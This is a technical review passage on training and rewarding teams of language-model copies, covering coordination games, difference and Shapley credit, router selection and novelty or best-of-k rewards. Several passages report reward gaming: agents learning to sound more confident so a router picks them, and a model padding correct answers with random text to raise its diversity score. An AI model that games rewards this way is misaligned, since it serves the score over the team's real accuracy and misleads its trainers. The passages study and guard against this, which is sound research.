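Collins, Hill and Brown (2026), in *Achieving Robust Performance using Minimal Communication in Resource Allocation Games*, work out which other copies each copy needs to see. They assume that the copies could all take different items and that no copy has two options of equal value. If every copy can see all the others, then in any equilibrium where each copy would lose by switching, no two copies share an item. To preserve such an equilibrium, copy $i$ needs to see copy $j$ only if $i$ could take $j$'s item and would prefer it to its own.

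In the case with A, B and C, the best division has copy 1 on B and copy 2 on A. Copy 1 has to see copy 2, because otherwise it would take A. Copy 2 already has its best option, so it doesn't need to see copy 1. If only copy 1 can see the other, the best division is the only equilibrium. Letting copy 2 see copy 1 too would bring back the bad equilibrium, in which copy 1 takes A and copy 2 takes C.

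For ten copies that can all choose among the same ten items, this method needs 45 of the 90 possible one-way links, because each copy has to see only the copies with better items. But the designer must know in advance which division to aim for, and with that information could assign the items directly.

#### Not seeing is different from not expecting

Players in the dispersal game can't see one another either, yet they collect more than 63% of the best value, far above the 10% that ten blind copies might get. In both cases, a copy that collides gets nothing. But a player in the dispersal game expects the others to be there and knows that the best item will be crowded, so it sometimes chooses another. A blind copy expects the full value of whatever it takes, so it behaves as if the designer rewarded every copy in full.

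The table compares the possibilities when each copy can choose any one item. The ten items in the last column are almost equally valuable.

| How a copy treats the others | Two copies, A worth 1 and B worth 0.5 | Ten copies, ten items |
|---|---|---|
| Acts as if alone | 1 | about 10% of the best value |
| Can't see them, but expects them to follow the same rule | 1.17 | about 65% |
| Sees their choices and switches in turn | 1.5 | 100% |

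A copy whose prompt doesn't mention teammates chooses its work without considering that other copies may choose the same work. Mentioning them is easy, but it helps only if the model takes this likely overlap into account, and models struggled to do so in Sinishaw and colleagues' tests.

### How often the worst case occurs

A guarantee covers every list of items and options, including very unusual ones. Wesley and Brown generated 18,000 random coverage problems with two to six agents and two to nine items, and found every equilibrium under marginal-contribution pay. The worst equilibrium in each problem averaged 95% of the best possible value, and none fell below 51.5%. In 8,353 of the problems, every equilibrium was equally good, often because there were more agents than were needed to cover the items. In the others, the worst equilibrium averaged 91%.

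In the problems where equilibria differed, agents that took turns switching did slightly better than the average equilibrium (97.2% against 96.5%), which suggests that taking turns tends to avoid the worst outcomes.

Wesley and Brown also removed links, so that some agents couldn't see others. Across roughly 270,000 problems with varying visibility between agents, only about 4% had an outcome worth half the optimum or less. Some problems no longer had any equilibrium in which every agent makes a definite choice. This can happen with two items if copy 1 sees only copy 2, copy 2 sees only copy 3, and copy 3 sees only copy 1. Each copy wants the item that the copy it sees hasn't taken, but with three copies in a circle, at least one always wants to switch.

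Paccagnan and Marden's simulations give some evidence that a better guarantee also comes with better results in ordinary problems. They generated 100,000 problems with ten agents each, and every agent succeeded 80% of the time.

| Payment rule | Guaranteed share of the best value | Lowest share observed |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal contribution | 55.6% | 71.5% |
| Equal shares | 56.8% | 74.4% |
| Rule designed for the best guarantee | 68.8% | 80.2% |

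The designed rule also produced fewer poor equilibria, although its designers had aimed only to improve the worst case.

Very bad cases with blind copies tend to depend on near-ties. Seaton and Brown (2021), in *The Price of Anarchy is Fragile in Single-Selection Coverage Games*, measure this by the smallest total amount $D$ that someone would have to add to the items' values to make the best division an equilibrium. If the most valuable item is worth 1 and $k$ copies are blind, the team gets at least

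$$\min\left\{\frac12,\ \frac{1}{k+1-D}\right\}$$

of the best value. In the case with nine blind copies, adding 0.01 to each copy's own item makes it equal to A, so $D$ is only 0.09. Slightly larger bonuses would move all nine copies off A and raise the total from 1 to almost 10. If the copies' own items were worth 0.67 instead of 0.99, $D$ would be 3 and the team would get one seventh of the best value.

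Some randomness in the agents' choices can have the same effect as these bonuses. Seaton and Brown simulated agents that usually chose the option with the higher reward but sometimes chose another. In one bad case, a moderate amount of randomness raised the average result from 9% to 46% of the best value. With more randomness, the agents wasted their effort on worthless items.

Raising a language model's temperature may not work as well, because a trained model can strongly prefer one of two equally good options, whereas Seaton and Brown's agents chose almost equally between options of almost equal value. Small bonuses have a similar weakness, because they work only if the model responds to small differences in reward.

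None of these simulations used language models, and their random problems probably differ from those a typical team of copies faces. Wesley and Brown gave each agent a random selection of the items, which spreads agents out even if they can't see one another's choices. Copies of one model usually have nearly the same options and prefer the same one. Without seeing one another's choices, they are therefore likely to fall further short of the best division than these averages suggest, and seeing those choices should help them more.

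The guarantees also require each copy to pursue its own reward. The duplicated projects in Anthropic's swarm don't contradict Vetta's theorem, because Anthropic did not reward each copy for what it added. To use the theorem, a designer would have to train or prompt the model to pursue such a reward. In a coverage game, the designer only has to check whether another copy took the same item to calculate the reward. When copies write one program or report together, the designer has to estimate what the result would have been without each copy's work.

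## Measuring each copy's contribution when a team is trained

A team that produces a single answer or report usually gets one score, which the designer has to turn into a training signal for each copy.

### Difference rewards

Researchers at NASA worked on this problem in the 1990s with simple learning programs. *Collective Intelligence for Control of Distributed Dynamical Systems* (Wolpert, Wheeler and Tumer, 1999) had 168 agents each choose, every week, which of seven nights to visit a bar. A night with $x$ visitors was worth $x\,e^{-x/6}$ to the group, which peaks at six visitors and falls almost to zero in a large crowd. Each agent learned from experience how much reward each night brought it, and chose the more rewarding nights more often.

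The experiment compared a shared reward, an equal split of each night's value among its visitors, and a reward equal to each agent's marginal contribution. Wolpert and colleagues called the last the "wonderful life" reward, after the Frank Capra film, because it measures how things would differ if the agent had never existed. Later work calls it a difference reward.

With an equal split, each visitor gets $e^{-x/6}$, so every agent looks for the emptiest night. The agents spread out evenly, with about 24 on each night, overcrowding all of them. With the difference reward, six agents settled on each of six nights and the other 132 all went on the remaining night. This happens because one more visitor to the crowded night barely lowers its value, while a seventh visitor to one of the other nights lowers that night's value more. After 2,000 weeks, the group's total in a typical run was 13.05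 with difference rewards and 3.25 with equal shares.

The shared reward also led to the best arrangement, but it took 6,500 weeks, more than 30 times as long as the difference reward. In a version where only one night counted, it took 1,250 weeks, five times as long as the difference reward. An agent's shared reward changes with the choices of 167 others, so the agent needs many weeks to learn which changes it caused.

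*Improving Search Algorithms by Using Intelligent Coordinates* gives the general form of these rewards as the team's result minus any quantity that doesn't depend on the agent's own choice. Every reward of this form ranks the agent's options as the team's result does. The designer can therefore choose what to subtract purely to make learning easier.

### Estimating the team without one copy

The most direct method is to delete a copy's output and rerun whatever came after it. A team of ten needs ten reruns, though a rerun may take little compute if it only repeats the last step, such as writing the final answer from nine reports instead of ten.

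If a team stops working when a copy is removed, a designer can instead have that copy write several replacement outputs, keep the other copies' outputs fixed, and compare the team's actual reward with its average reward over the replacements. With five replacements per copy, a team of ten needs 50 reruns. *Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs* (Ben-Gal and Tong, 2026) shows how to avoid these reruns by using ordinary training data to train a second model that predicts the team's reward from a random selection of the copies' outputs.

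Deletion and replacement can give a copy very different credit. Suppose copy 1 always checks hypothesis A and copy 2 always checks B. Deleting copy 1's work lowers the team's reward by 1, so its credit under deletion is 1. Its credit under replacement is 0, because a new attempt by copy 1 would check A again. Either number works for training, which only has to determine whether the copy should do something more often than it does now.

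Calculating the Shapley value exactly requires the result of every possible subset of the team. Ten copies have 1,024 subsets, and only the results for the full team and the empty team are known in advance. Averaging over a few random orders of adding copies to the team takes less computation, with up to nine reruns per order.

| Method, for ten copies | Extra runs per team attempt |
|---|---|
| Delete each copy's output in turn | 10 |
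| Replace each copy's output five times | 50 |
| Trained predictor | 0, plus the cost of training it |
| Shapley value, exact | up to 1,022 |
| Shapley value from 20 random orders | up to 180 |

In *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (2025), Yang, Mallick and colleagues propose Shapley credit for teams of language models but do not test it. To find the result of a smaller team, they would replay the recorded run up to the missing agent's first turn and have the remaining agents continue from there. They expect an agent that duplicates another's work to earn almost nothing. That is wrong for two copies, because the Shapley value gives each of them half the credit for A when both check it. Each copy's credit approaches zero only when many copies do the same work.

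The simpler method of giving each copy one fixed number for its worth, whoever else is on the team, can't account for duplicated work. Ben-Gal and Tong prove that such numbers can add up to the value of every possible group only if the agents never interact. Duplication is an interaction in this sense because two copies on A are worth 1 each alone but still only 1 together.

### Why contribution credit only reduces noise

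Reinforcement learning usually changes a model's weights by an amount proportional to

$$X\,\nabla \log \pi(a)$$

where $\pi(a)$ is the probability that the model gave to the output $a$ and $X$ is the training signal for that output. The second factor is the direction in which the weights must move to make $a$ more likely. A large $X$ moves them far in that direction, and a negative $X$ moves them the other way.

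If a copy's reward were the same whatever it wrote, training would change nothing on average. Probabilities sum to 1, so making one output more likely makes others less likely, and these changes cancel exactly on average. We can therefore subtract from the reward any quantity that doesn't depend on the copy's output without changing the average update. Marginal contribution is the shared reward minus the team's result without the copy. That result doesn't depend on the copy's output, so rewarding the copy for its marginal contribution gives the same average update as giving it the shared reward.

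The two-hypothesis example confirms this. A is worth 1 and B is worth 0.5, and the other copy chooses A with probability $q$. The table shows a copy's expected reward for each choice.

| Signal | If it chooses A | If it chooses B | Advantage of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared reward | $1.5-0.5q$ | $0.5+q$ | $1-1.5q$ |
| Marginal contribution | $1-q$ | $0.5q$ | $1-1.5q$ |
| Shapley value, by deletion | $1-0.5q$ | $0.25+0.25q$ | $0.75-0.75q$ |
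| Own result | $1$ | $0.5$ | $0.5$ |

Shared reward and marginal contribution both push the copy toward A when $q$ is below 2/3 and toward B when it is above. The Shapley value pushes it toward A unless the other copy always chooses A, because it also counts what the copy would add to an empty team, where A is always better. Ben-Gal and Tong prove that replacing missing copies' outputs with average ones, instead of deleting them, removes this problem. With deletion, only the comparison with the whole rest of the team is guaranteed to keep the right average.

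Since the average update is the same, rewarding marginal contribution can help only by making individual updates less noisy. With two copies that each choose A half the time, it doesn't reduce the noise. After subtracting each signal's average, which is common practice, the variance of one copy's update is 0.625 under both the shared reward and marginal contribution. Suppose eight more copies work on other things, and each adds 1 or 0 to the team's result with equal chance. Under the shared reward, the variance rises to 8.625 because the copy's update now also depends on the other eight copies' random results. Under marginal contribution, it stays at 0.625.

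### Paying only the selected agent

In many systems, several agents answer the same question and a program called a router picks one answer to deliver. Only the delivered answer gets a score. Ben-Gal and Tong call rewarding only the agent that wrote it winner-take-all, and they show what is wrong with this method in a case with two agents. The router delivers agent 1's answer with probability 0.8 and agent 2's with probability 0.2, and a right answer is worth 1.

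| Who is right | Average shared reward | Winner-take-all pay for agent 1 | Agent 1's marginal contribution | Reward agent 1 takes from agent 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Only agent 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Only agent 2 | 0.2 | 0 | −0.8 | 0.8 |

Without agent 1, the router would always deliver agent 2's answer. So when both are right, agent 1 adds nothing but still receives a reward of 0.8. When only agent 2 is right, agent 1 lowers the team's expected result from 1 to 0.2 but is not penalized. In every row, agent 1's reward equals its marginal contribution plus the reward that agent 2 loses because agent 1 is present.

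Winner-take-all reward, which goes only to the agent the router selects, gives agents a reason to get selected even when that makes the team less accurate. Suppose agent 1 is right half the time and agent 2 is right 90% of the time. If agent 1 learns to sound more confident and raises its chance of selection from 0.8 to 0.9, its average reward rises from 0.40 to 0.45, while the team's accuracy falls from 58% to 54%. Ben-Gal and Tong prove that winner-take-all trains each agent to maximize its own expected reward, so the average update leaves out exactly the agent's effect on the other agents' expected reward. This error disappears if the router ignores the content of the answers. They also simulated eight small systems in which they could calculate every update exactly, and winner-take-all ended up performing worse than shared reward in all of them.

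#### Estimating contributions from one graded answer

A router system also makes marginal contribution harder to measure. To know how the team would have done without agent 1, the designer needs to know how good the other answers were, and those usually aren't graded. One solution is to predict each answer's quality, then correct the prediction when the router picks that answer and someone grades it. The correction has to count for more when the router rarely picks the answer. In the two-agent case, the router picks agent 2 one time in five, so any error in the prediction for agent 2 is multiplied by five. If the router picked agent 2 only 2% of the time, the error would be multiplied by 50.

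This estimate is correct on average, but Ben-Gal and Tong found it far too noisy in practice. They trained three agents on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The agents all used Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, and each had its own small add-on of trainable weights. The table shows the average squared size of an agent's update relative to that under shared reward, so a number below 1 means less noise than shared reward.

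| Signal | After 25 updates | After 150 updates |
|---|---|---|
| Exact marginal contribution | 0.26 | 0.48 |
| Estimated marginal contribution | 1.90 | 15.4 |
| Hybrid signal | 0.66 | 0.80 |
| Winner-take-all | 0.59 | 0.60 |

The exact contribution requires grading every answer, so it served only as a benchmark. The estimate became much noisier during training because the router grew more confident and picked some agents very rarely. For the part that describes the team without the agent, the hybrid signal drops the correction and relies on a simple prediction of an answer's quality, which is the share of other answers to the same problem that have the same final number. This prediction can easily be wrong, because copies that make the same mistake will agree. But a wrong prediction doesn't change the average update, because the prediction doesn't depend on the agent's own answers.

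#### Training with three and nine agents

Using a less noisy training signal made no difference with three agents. Over seven runs of 500 updates, accuracy rose by 3.3 percentage points with the hybrid signal, 4.6 with shared reward and 3.4 with the estimated contribution. Ben-Gal and Tong had preregistered four predictions about training, and all four failed. With so few agents, shared reward was only about 1.4 times as noisy as the hybrid signal.

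They expected a larger effect in larger teams, because each agent's shared reward includes random variation from more teammates. For one of the roles, the estimated contribution before training had 0.41 times the noise of shared reward with three agents, 0.15 with six and 0.09 with nine. These figures come from a router that picks every agent equally often, which keeps the corrections small. With nine agents, an error is multiplied by only 9/8.

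The test with nine agents used that router. Three agents in each team stayed untrained, and the other six were two sets of three identical copies. Within each set, one copy learned from shared reward, one from winner-take-all and one from the estimated contribution, so all three were trained in the same team and under the same random conditions. A copy "collapsed" if its accuracy ended more than five points below its accuracy before training.

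| Learning rate | Shared reward: gain in points (collapsed) | Winner-take-all | Estimated contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5\times10^{-6}$ | +0.3 (0 of 10) | +2.1 (0 of 10) | +4.6 (0 of 10) |
| $1\times10^{-5}$ | +2.8 (0 of 10) | +6.5 (0 of 10) | +4.9 (0 of 10) |
| $2\times10^{-5}$ | −11.7 (4 of 10) | +2.4 (1 of 10) | +8.3 (0 of 10) |
| $4\times10^{-5}$ | −45.2 (6 of 6) | −10.9 (3 of 6) | −7.5 (3 of 6) |
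| $8\times10^{-5}$ | −58.4 (6 of 6) | −56.0 (6 of 6) | −49.7 (5 of 6) |

At the three lowest learning rates, the copy trained on its own contribution beat the copy trained on shared reward in 24 of 30 comparisons, which is very unlikely by chance ($p = 0.000075$). Its best learning rate was also twice as high, as the theory predicts for a less noisy signal. When each copy used its best rate, the one trained on its contribution gained 5.5 points more, with an uncertainty range of 0.1 to 20 points.

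Contribution credit beat winner-take-all in 21 of 30 comparisons, which could be due to chance ($p = 0.071$). Winner-take-all had no bias in this test because the router picked at random, regardless of the answers. The bias would return with a router that chooses based on the answers.

### What the credit does to duplicated work

Contribution credit discourages duplication only if the team's reward already gives nothing for repeated work, as a coverage reward does. Shared reward then trains copies, on average, to avoid duplicating each other's work, and contribution credit does the same with less noise. The extra calculation may help little with a team of two or three copies, but it could greatly reduce the training needed for a team of thirty.

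Rewarding each copy for its own result, as in the last row of the two-hypothesis table, leads both copies to choose A, just as full pay does in the dispersal game. Grading each copy's answer separately is easy and gives a clear signal, but it does not discourage herding.

Some team rewards also favor duplicated work. If the team's score is the average of its members' scores, two copies on A score 1 and a split scores 0.75. Accurately measuring each copy's contribution to that score would only teach the copies to converge on A faster. The nine-agent test used a reward of this kind, because its router picked an agent at random and so was right as often as the average agent. The agents also never saw one another's work or divided any tasks. The test is therefore good evidence that contribution credit speeds up training in larger teams, but not that it reduces duplication. Rewards for whole sets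 of attempts, such as one given when at least one attempt succeeds, change the team's score itself.

#### When all copies share one set of weights

Ben-Gal and Tong give each agent its own trainable weights, and their proof assumes this. The argument extends to copies that share all their weights if the copies write independently of one another. The update to the shared weights is the sum of the copies' updates, and its average still doesn't change when we subtract from each copy's reward an amount that doesn't depend on that copy's output.

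Sharing weights does change where training ends up, because copies with separate weights can break the symmetry without any labels. Suppose two such copies both choose A with probability 2/3, and chance then makes copy 2 choose A slightly more often. Copy 1 now has a higher expected reward from B than from A, so training moves it toward B. That raises copy 2's expected reward from A, and the two keep moving apart until copy 1 always chooses B and copy 2 always chooses A, for a coverage of 1.5.

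Two copies that share weights and see the same context can't learn to behave differently this way, because every update changes both. More accurate credit gets them to 2/3 sooner, where coverage is 1.17, but they can't do better than that unless their contexts differ.

Shared reward also wastes some attempts when the copies share weights. Suppose each copy chooses A half the time and B half the time, and in one attempt one chooses A and the other chooses B. Shared reward pushes the model equally toward both choices, and the two changes cancel because they apply to the same weights. The model learns nothing from this attempt, in which the copies divided the work, and learns only from those in which both make the same choice. Marginal contribution gives 1 to the copy on A and 0.5 to the copy on B, so the model does learn from this attempt that A is worth more.

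### Credit in planner-and-worker teams

*Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) tests rewarding each member of a team for its own contribution when the members share weights. Its method, SHARP, uses one model as both the planner, which hands out subtasks, and the workers, which search the web or run code. Each worker's reward depends on whether the team's final answer is right, how much the worker contributed and, to a much smaller degree, whether its tool calls were valid. The planner's contribution is based on the average of its workers' positive contributions.

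SHARP uses the deletion method, with one rerun per worker. It hides the worker's output, has the model answer again and subtracts the new score from the old one. It doesn't average over subsets, although the "S" stands for Shapley. The rerun keeps the other workers' results, some of which may exist only because of what the hidden worker found. If so, the new score still depends on the hidden worker, and subtracting it is no longer guaranteed to leave the average update unchanged.

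With Qwen3-8B, an open eight-billion-parameter model, SHARP averaged 32.56 on four sets of questions that require search or reasoning over several steps. MATPO, a similar planner-and-worker method that relies on shared reward, averaged 30.81, and a single agent trained by reinforcement learning averaged 27.89. *Who Deserves the Reward?* emphasizes an average gain of 14% over multi-agent systems, but that average includes an untrained system. The 1.75-point gain over MATPO is a better measure of how much it helps to credit each copy for its own contribution.

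The gain was larger on MuSiQue, the set that supplied the training questions, where accuracy rose from 47.00% to 50.76%. Giving contribution credit only to the planner raised it to 47.60%, and giving credit only to the workers raised it to 48.00%, so most of the improvement depended on giving credit to both. The MuSiQue test had 200 questions, so the full gain amounts to about seven or eight more correct answers. Measuring contributions roughly doubled the time per training batch, from 684 to 1,345 seconds, but the trained team used about 8,300 tokens per question instead of 9,100.

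SHARP didn't measure how often workers repeated one another's work, but its credit scores offer some indirect evidence. The share of worker calls that turned a wrong answer into a right one rose from 11.03% to 12.96%, and the share that did the opposite fell from 5.48% to 4.40%. Even after training, about 83% of calls didn't change whether the answer was right. Some of these may have been duplicates, while others may have found nothing useful or looked up information the planner already had. To tell these cases apart, a designer would have to compare what the workers searched for and found.

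#### A thinker and a solver

*Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-agent Collaboration* (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2026) studies a simpler team, in which a Thinker writes reasoning about a mathematics problem and a Solver reads it and gives the answer. The method, CCPO, also has the Solver answer the problem alone, which takes one extra Solver run for each joint attempt. The Thinker's credit is the pair's score minus the Solver's solo score. The Solver can't be credited in the same way, because removing it would leave no answer to score, so its reward is a blend of the joint and solo scores.

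The Thinker gets no credit for helping the Solver reach an answer that the Solver would have got right anyway. Under a shared reward, the Thinker would have received the full reward. Li and colleagues designed the credit to discourage this kind of free-riding.

The experiments compared CCPO with shared reward for four models, using the same training algorithm and 7,500 training problems. The table shows accuracy on MATH500, which resembles the training problems, and AMC23, a set of competition problems.

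| Model | MATH500: shared reward | MATH500: CCPO | AMC23: shared reward | AMC23: CCPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 60.0% | 61.0% | 20.0% | 35.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.8% | 53.4% | 25.0% | 35.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 75.4% | 77.6% | 57.5% | 45.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 78.0% | 79.4% | 42.5% | 52.5% |

Across all five test sets, CCPO did better in 13 of the 18 comparisons that Li and colleagues report for these models. But each result comes from a single run, and CCPO used more computing power. Under a different training algorithm, the model Olmo 3 7B scored 84.4% on MATH500 with CCPO and 87.0% with shared reward. Overall, the results suggest a small benefit that varies with the model and the test.

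The results may be uneven partly because CCPO compares each joint attempt with a single solo attempt, whose score also varies by chance. Suppose the pair and the Solver alone each get some problem right half the time, independently. The pair's score has a variance of 0.25, but the difference between the two scores has a variance of 0.5, so the credit is noisier than the shared reward it replaces. Li and colleagues acknowledge that subtracting the solo score reduces noise only when the solo score predicts the joint score well enough.

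The standard training algorithm used here and in SHARP also divides the signals for each problem by their spread. Ben-Gal and Tong found that this step can make their hybrid signal noisier than shared reward. The hybrid signal had less noise than shared reward without the step, but 1.92 times as much with it. Their result that the average update stays the same also doesn't cover training that includes this step.

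Li and colleagues checked whether the Solver used the Thinker's reasoning by removing that reasoning after training. Accuracy fell on each of three models, by 1.4 to 4.6 points. They didn't measure how much of the reasoning the Solver repeated. The Thinker and Solver work in sequence on the same problem, so they have no separate items to divide.

### Choosing which advice to keep

*Collaborative Multi-Agent Test-Time Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compares several ways of assigning credit without training any weights. Three copies of GPT-5, each playing a different medical specialist, discuss a patient with a rare disease for up to three rounds. A coordinator then writes a ranked list of ten diagnoses. After 30 cases, the system scores every remark and turns the top quarter into short pieces of advice, which the specialists can look up in later cases.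 The credit rule affects only which remarks become advice.

In the "naive" version, another model grades each remark, and the specialists share credit for the final result in proportion to their grades. The difference version compares the discussion with and without a specialist's remark. The Shapley version averages these comparisons over a sample of orders. The table shows how often the correct disease came first or within the first few places on the list.

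| Credit rule | First place | Top 3 | Top 5 | Top 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 39% | 51% | 61% | 75% |
| Difference | 40% | 53% | 61% | 74% |
| Shapley | 35% | 49% | 59% | 75% |

Hu and colleagues recommend the difference rule as the default, but it beat the naive rule by only one or two points, and each set of advice came from just 30 cases. The Shapley rule's lower score for first place is clearer. Hu and colleagues report that it favored remarks about maintaining consensus and taking colleagues' comments into account, which help a little in almost any group. A remark that settles the diagnosis may matter a lot in one discussion and hardly at all in others, so averaging over many groups lowers the remark's score. The Shapley rule also needs many more comparisons, and its estimates are noisier when only a small sample of orders is used.

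The same preference could harm a team that is supposed to divide its work. Advice to stay close to one's colleagues would tend to make the copies' work more alike, while a remark that opens a new line of work might score well only in the group that lacked it. The experiment doesn't show whether this happened. Between rounds, the system removes repeated points from the specialists' shared notes, but Hu and colleagues don't report how many it removed under each rule.

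## Rewarding novelty and rewarding whole sets of attempts

Contribution credit can discourage duplicated work only if the team's score does. Ordinary reinforcement learning only raises the average score of separate attempts, and developers have changed this in two ways. A novelty bonus gives an attempt extra reward for differing from other attempts. A set-level reward gives a group of attempts one score, such as the score of its best member or a measure of how widely its members differ. Both methods matter for teams because several training attempts at one problem are like copies working alone with the same weights and context.

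*Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (Si, Yang and colleagues, 2026) trained a model without rewarding novelty or whole sets of attempts. The model, Qwen3-30B, proposed changes to the code that trains a small language model, and a separate system ran each proposal and returned the result as the reward. Two simple ideas accounted for 51 of 128 proposals in the first round and 119 of 128 by round 68. The average result improved, but the best result in each round did not.

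### Comparing words, meanings and effects

The simplest novelty bonus compares wording. Si and colleagues tried this on a related task, in which the model proposed better ways to train another model on mathematics. They measured how many words each proposal shared with those of the previous round and subtracted this overlap from the reward. The overlap stayed steady during training, but the results were "not markedly better" than with the plain reward, and the researchers stopped the run early. They had seen the collapse onto two dominant ideas on the other task, so this trial doesn't show whether the penalty would have prevented it.

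A model can reduce the word overlap between its attempts without trying a new approach, and even a comparison of program structure can miss this. Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, count two programs as different if their syntax trees differ, which ignores layout but not how the code is arranged. To illustrate varied output, they print three programs that check whether two numbers have the same number of digits. One divides each number by ten until it reaches zero. The other two convert the numbers to text and compare the lengths, differing only in which intermediate results they store.

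Embedding models compare meanings, so a reward based on them is harder to game by rewording, but it can still favor duplicates if it averages the distances between attempts. *Patch the Distribution Mismatch* (2026) defines the distance between two answers as $(1-\cos)/2$, where the cosine is 1 for identical embeddings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. Suppose four attempts form two pairs of duplicates, and the embeddings of one pair are opposite to those of the other. Their average distance is 2/3, while four unrelated ideas have an average distance of only 1/2 and so would earn a smaller reward.

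In *Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses*, Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) trained a model to recommend a city to visit. With the ordinary reward, it kept recommending the same city. When they rewarded the average distance between answers, it mostly recommended two cities. They got the widest range by rewarding the determinant of the table of similarities between answers, which is 0 if any two answers are identical and 1 if all are unrelated.

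Their training method softens this measure to keep it stable. It adds 1 to each diagonal entry of the table, takes the logarithm of the determinant, and credits each attempt with the amount the result falls when that attempt is left out. Two identical attempts still earn $\ln 1.5$, or 0.41, each, while two unrelated attempts earn 0.69 each. The credit per attempt shrinks as duplicates accumulate, falling to 0.12 in a group of eight identical attempts.

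When attempts are plans that a program can carry out, a designer can compare what the plans do. In *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) train a model to propose changes to the recipes for training other models. They translate each proposal into exact settings and code, and count two proposals as the same if the settings and code match, so rewording a proposal does not make it count as new.

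### Comparing with the batch and with the past

In the method that Lin and colleagues published in October 2026, the model sees a task and a history of earlier proposals with their outcomes, then writes eight new proposals separately. Running every experiment would cost too much, so a second model predicts how much each proposal would help, and this prediction is the main part of the reward.

A proposal that matches one in the history scores below every valid proposal in its group of eight, however large its predicted gain. A proposal that matches an earlier one in the same group gets zero for a predicted gain but keeps the full penalty for a predicted loss. Proposals also get a small bonus if their general approach, such as changing the learning-rate schedule, is rare within the group.

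Some proposals then go on to real experiments. In the rounds that supply them, a valid proposal with a positive predicted gain receives another bonus of

$$\frac{0.2\,\sigma}{\sqrt{1+N}}$$

where $\sigma$ is the spread of the predicted rewards in the group and $N$ is how many times the same change has already come up for that task. A new change earns a fifth of the spread. After three earlier occurrences it earns a tenth, and after 99 it earns a fiftieth. The bonus is small enough that a clearly better prediction usually outweighs it.

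When proposals within a group match, the first keeps its full reward and the repeats get zero. This is more lenient than Collet and Korman's dispersal game, where players who make the same choice all get nothing. Because the order within a group is arbitrary, two identical good proposals each get half the reward on average. That matches the equal-shares rule, which left both copies on hypothesis A in the two-hypothesis example. The bonus for rare approaches adds some of the pressure to spread out that this rule lacks.

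A novelty bonus should compare each answer with past answers and with the other answers in its batch. Copies that start at the same time are not in one another's history, so a bonus based only on the past would reward all of them for the same new idea. If the bonus considered only the current batch, the model could return to the same set of ideas in every round. *ExTra* (2026) makes both comparisons, using a memory of past answers to the same problem.

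*When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (2026) instead compares attempts with a fixed reference, a frozen earlier version of the model. It gives a bonus to correct attempts whose reasoning that version would have been unlikely to produce. If the comparison were with the current model, the reference would change during training and the bonus would weaken.

After training, Lin and colleagues' 27-billion-parameter model made proposals that improved ordinary language models by an average of 0.017 bits per byte in real experiments, compared with 0.007 for proposals from GPT-6 Sol. Their main ablations changed which real experiments the predicting model could see, but not the novelty rules. The result therefore shows that the whole method works, but not how much the novelty rules contributed.

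### Keeping quality ahead of novelty

A model can produce an unusual answer far more easily than a correct one, so a diversity bonus can reward wrong answers. *Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning* (2025) notes that this is a particular danger on hard problems, where correct answers are rare but unusual ones are always easy to produce. It therefore gives the bonus only to correct solutions, as does *ExTra*.

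Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues found that a model could raise its diversity score by adding random text after a correct answer. A gate that checked only the final answer would have let this through. They switched to a reward model, which scores the quality of the whole response. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) withholds diversity credit from responses below a quality threshold set for each prompt, and it also penalizes excessive length, the wrong language and stray formatting.

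The effect of a bonus also depends on when it is added. GRPO, a widely used training algorithm, subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward and divides the result by the group's spread. If all eight attempts at a problem are wrong, their rewards differ only in the ungated bonus. Dividing by the spread then inflates these differences until they count as much as the difference between right and wrong does on other problems. *ExTra* avoids this by adding its bonus after the division.

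This inflation may explain why one of the ideas that Si and colleagues tested did so badly. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had proposed adding up to 0.15 to each attempt's reward, before normalization, for sharing few words with the other attempts, whether or not it was correct. The model trained this way solved 19.2% of the validation problems, compared with 48.0% under the unmodified method. The result comes from a single run, which also changed the learning rate.

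In *Evolving Language Models without Labels*, Zhou, Liang and colleagues (2025) rank quality strictly before novelty. Their method, EVOL-RL, trains on problems without known answers, so it treats the most common answer in a group of attempts as the right one. Attempts that give this answer receive a reward between 0.5 and 1, and the rest receive one between −1 and −0.5. An embedding model measures the novelty of each attempt's reasoning. Novelty only determines where the reward falls within its range, so a minority answer can never outscore a majority one.

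The table shows how EVOL-RL performed with and without the novelty reward, for one model trained on two sets of problems. The last column is the share of problems that at least one of 16 attempts solved.

| Trained on | Tested on | Novelty reward | One attempt | Best of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | yes | 19.0% | 43.2% |
| MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | no | 12.1% | 27.0% |
| AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | yes | 17.1% | 42.0% |
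| AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | no | 15.9% | 37.4% |

The novelty reward helped in both settings, but much less in the second, where a term that keeps the model's choice of tokens varied was more important. Without that term, the scores there fell to 6.6% and 27.8%. Comparisons of EVOL-RL with other methods therefore overstate what novelty alone can do. They are still striking, since training on the majority vote alone gave only 4.6% and 18.5% on AIME 2025, the latter well below the untrained model's 30.0%.

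### Rewarding the best of several attempts

A set-level reward needs no measure of difference. The most common one, called pass@k, is the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, all of them fail with probability $(1-p)^k$, so the reward is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

When attempts earn scores other than 0 and 1, the corresponding reward is the highest score in the group, known as best-of-k or max@k.

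To see what this does to training, consider how much the reward rises when $p$ rises slightly. Under ordinary training the rate is always 1. Under pass@k it is

$$k\,(1-p)^{k-1}$$

which depends on how often the model already solves the problem. The table gives this weight for groups of eight.

| Chance that one attempt succeeds | Chance that at least one of eight does | Weight of the problem in training |
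|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7.7% | 7.5 |
| 10% | 57% | 3.8 |
| 30% | 94% | 0.66 |
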